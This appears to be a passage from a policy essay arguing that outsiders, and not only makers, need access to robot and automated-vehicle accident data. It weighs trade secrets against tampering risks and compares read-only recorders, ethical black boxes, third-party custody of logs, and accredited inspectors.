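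Makers can also fairly object that competitors would benefit from seeing their source code. Courts and authorities can already limit this risk, for example by letting a named expert read the code under a duty of confidentiality. Trade secrets justify limits on who can read the code and what they may publish, but not withholding it from a court or authority that needs it.

The best argument for a lock is that without one, people could alter evidence after an accident. A site manager who had raised the robot's speed cap, for example, could change the log before an inspector arrived. People may also destroy evidence unintentionally. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer in Benavides, warned that switching on the car's computer could start automatic processes, including software updates, that put the data at risk.

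This risk applies to the maker too. Kushner reports that the Tesla technician who handled the computer had no training in recovering forensic data and took no steps to protect it. A lock that admits only the maker does not protect evidence from the maker, which may have the most to lose.

### The case for outside access

Outsiders find defects that makers have missed or not disclosed. The vacuum cleaner flaws that researchers and customers reported are one example, and Dragon Sector's findings would be another if the court accepts them. A maker's engineers may know the product better, but they have less reason to test whether its published description is true.

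Benavides supports outside access even if the judge was right that Tesla did not hide the data. For more than a year, Tesla gave the plaintiffs and the court wrong information about what data it had. She found that this was a negligent mistake, and an honest company with the only readable copy can make the same mistake without anyone noticing.

Access to data can also clear a maker of wrongdoing, and a denial that outsiders can check is more valuable to both the public and the maker. In a separate lawsuit over a 2021 crash near Houston, lawyers for five injured police officers alleged that Tesla had probably deleted Autopilot data. According to a correction to Kushner's article, the lawyers found during discovery that Tesla had not deleted the data.

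The arguments for locking robots support strict control over who may change a robot and careful rules for copying its data, but they do not support letting only the maker read that data.

### Read-only access

Road vehicles already have a limited form of read-only access. Many cars contain an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data on speed, braking and seat belts around a crash. Under US federal rules, a carmaker that installs one must ensure that a tool for reading it is commercially available. Under federal law, the data belongs to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and anyone else generally needs consent, a court order or a legal exception to retrieve it.

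The EU has required these recorders in all new cars and vans since July 2024, but allows national authorities to use the data only for accident research and analysis. Neither system requires the recorders to keep the kind of camera and planning data at issue in Benavides.

A robot's read-only connection should send out copies of records without accepting commands. The connection works best if the recorder has its own power supply, so that an investigator can read the records while the robot's main computer stays off. A password-protected connection is not read-only if the same login can also install software.

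### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka proposed the ethical black box in 2017 as a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a rugged, secure unit that would continuously store time-stamped sensor readings, motor outputs and the robot's internal state. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that recording internal states would let an investigator find out why the robot made a wrong decision as well as what it did.

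In the warehouse, such a recorder might show that the laser scanner detected a worker at 1.4 metres and that the control software sent the brake command 0.3 seconds later, whereas ceiling camera footage would show only that the robot stopped too late.

The recorder would overwrite old data when its memory was full. *Robot Accident Investigation* reports that aircraft recorders typically store 17 to 25 hours of data, and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. Even a 25-hour recording would not include a change made to the speed cap three weeks earlier, so the robot would still need an intervention log.

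*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for a recorder for social robots, which are designed to interact with people. The recorder can be a separate device or a software module. A software module costs less, but it may fail if the robot's computer does, and whoever controls that computer may be able to alter the module.

Researchers have tried the idea in staged accidents. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act out an accident in which one of them wore a powered frame that supports the upper body. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and witnesses and compared their statements with the recorder's data to determine what happened, why, and how to prevent a recurrence.

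This was a useful test of the investigation process, but no real company's money or reputation depended on the result. A harder test would give one participant the maker's passwords and a motive to hide the fault. Researchers still have to decide what the recorder should store, how often and for how long, and how to protect the privacy of people it records.

### Logs that a third party holds

A maker cannot lose a record unnoticed if an independent body holds a full copy or a fingerprint of it. The body can use a fingerprint to check whether somebody has changed the record, but it needs a full copy to restore a deleted one.

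Fingerprints need far less storage than full copies. A typical fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so hourly fingerprints from one robot would fill about 280 kilobytes in a year. Eight cameras that each produce five megabits per second would fill 18 gigabytes in an hour. It would therefore be sensible to deposit fingerprints continuously and full copies only after a collision or an emergency stop.

If an independent body had held a fingerprint of McGee's crash package, the plaintiffs could have shown in 2023 that the package existed. If the body had held a full copy, they would not have needed to recover the package from the car.

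However, a central store of robot video would attract thieves. Encryption could reduce this risk if the owner, the maker and the custodian each held one of three keys and any two were needed to read a file, so that none of them could read it or block access alone. An injured bystander would hold no key, so a court would need the power to order two of the key holders to use theirs.

German insurers have proposed an independent trustee for data from automated cars. No law appears to require one for robots in general, and no one seems to have publicly tested the idea with real robot accidents.

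### Accredited inspectors

An accredited inspector could read software that the maker does not want to publish and tell the public only the answer to a specific question. In the Newag dispute, the question might be whether the software can stop a train because of where the train was serviced.

The inspector must be independent of the maker. Europe's scheme for vetting car mechanics offers a model for this, though inspectors of robot software would also need to show technical skill. Independent researchers would still be needed, because inspectors usually investigate reported problems, while Sammy Azdoufal came across the Romo flaw by chance.

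| Design | In law | Tests so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Event data recorders in road vehicles | Routine use after car crashes | Records too little about automated decisions |
| Ethical black box | No requirement for robots | Staged accidents with volunteers | No agreed list of data or privacy rules |
| Third-party custody | No general requirement for robots | No public trial with real robot accidents | Privacy, and who pays |
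| Official inspectors | EU market surveillance powers; UK vehicle inspectors not yet fully in force | Product checks in the EU | Too few experts, and limited access for victims |
| Accredited private inspectors | Related schemes for car repair and product approval | None for disputed robot software | Dependence on whoever pays |

A warehouse can get some of this protection through its purchase contract, without waiting for legislation. The contract can require the maker to preserve every copy of the relevant data after an injury, provide it in a documented format and allow a joint inspection before anyone switches the robot on. If the robot is leased, the contract should also bar the maker from collecting it until the investigator has copied the data.
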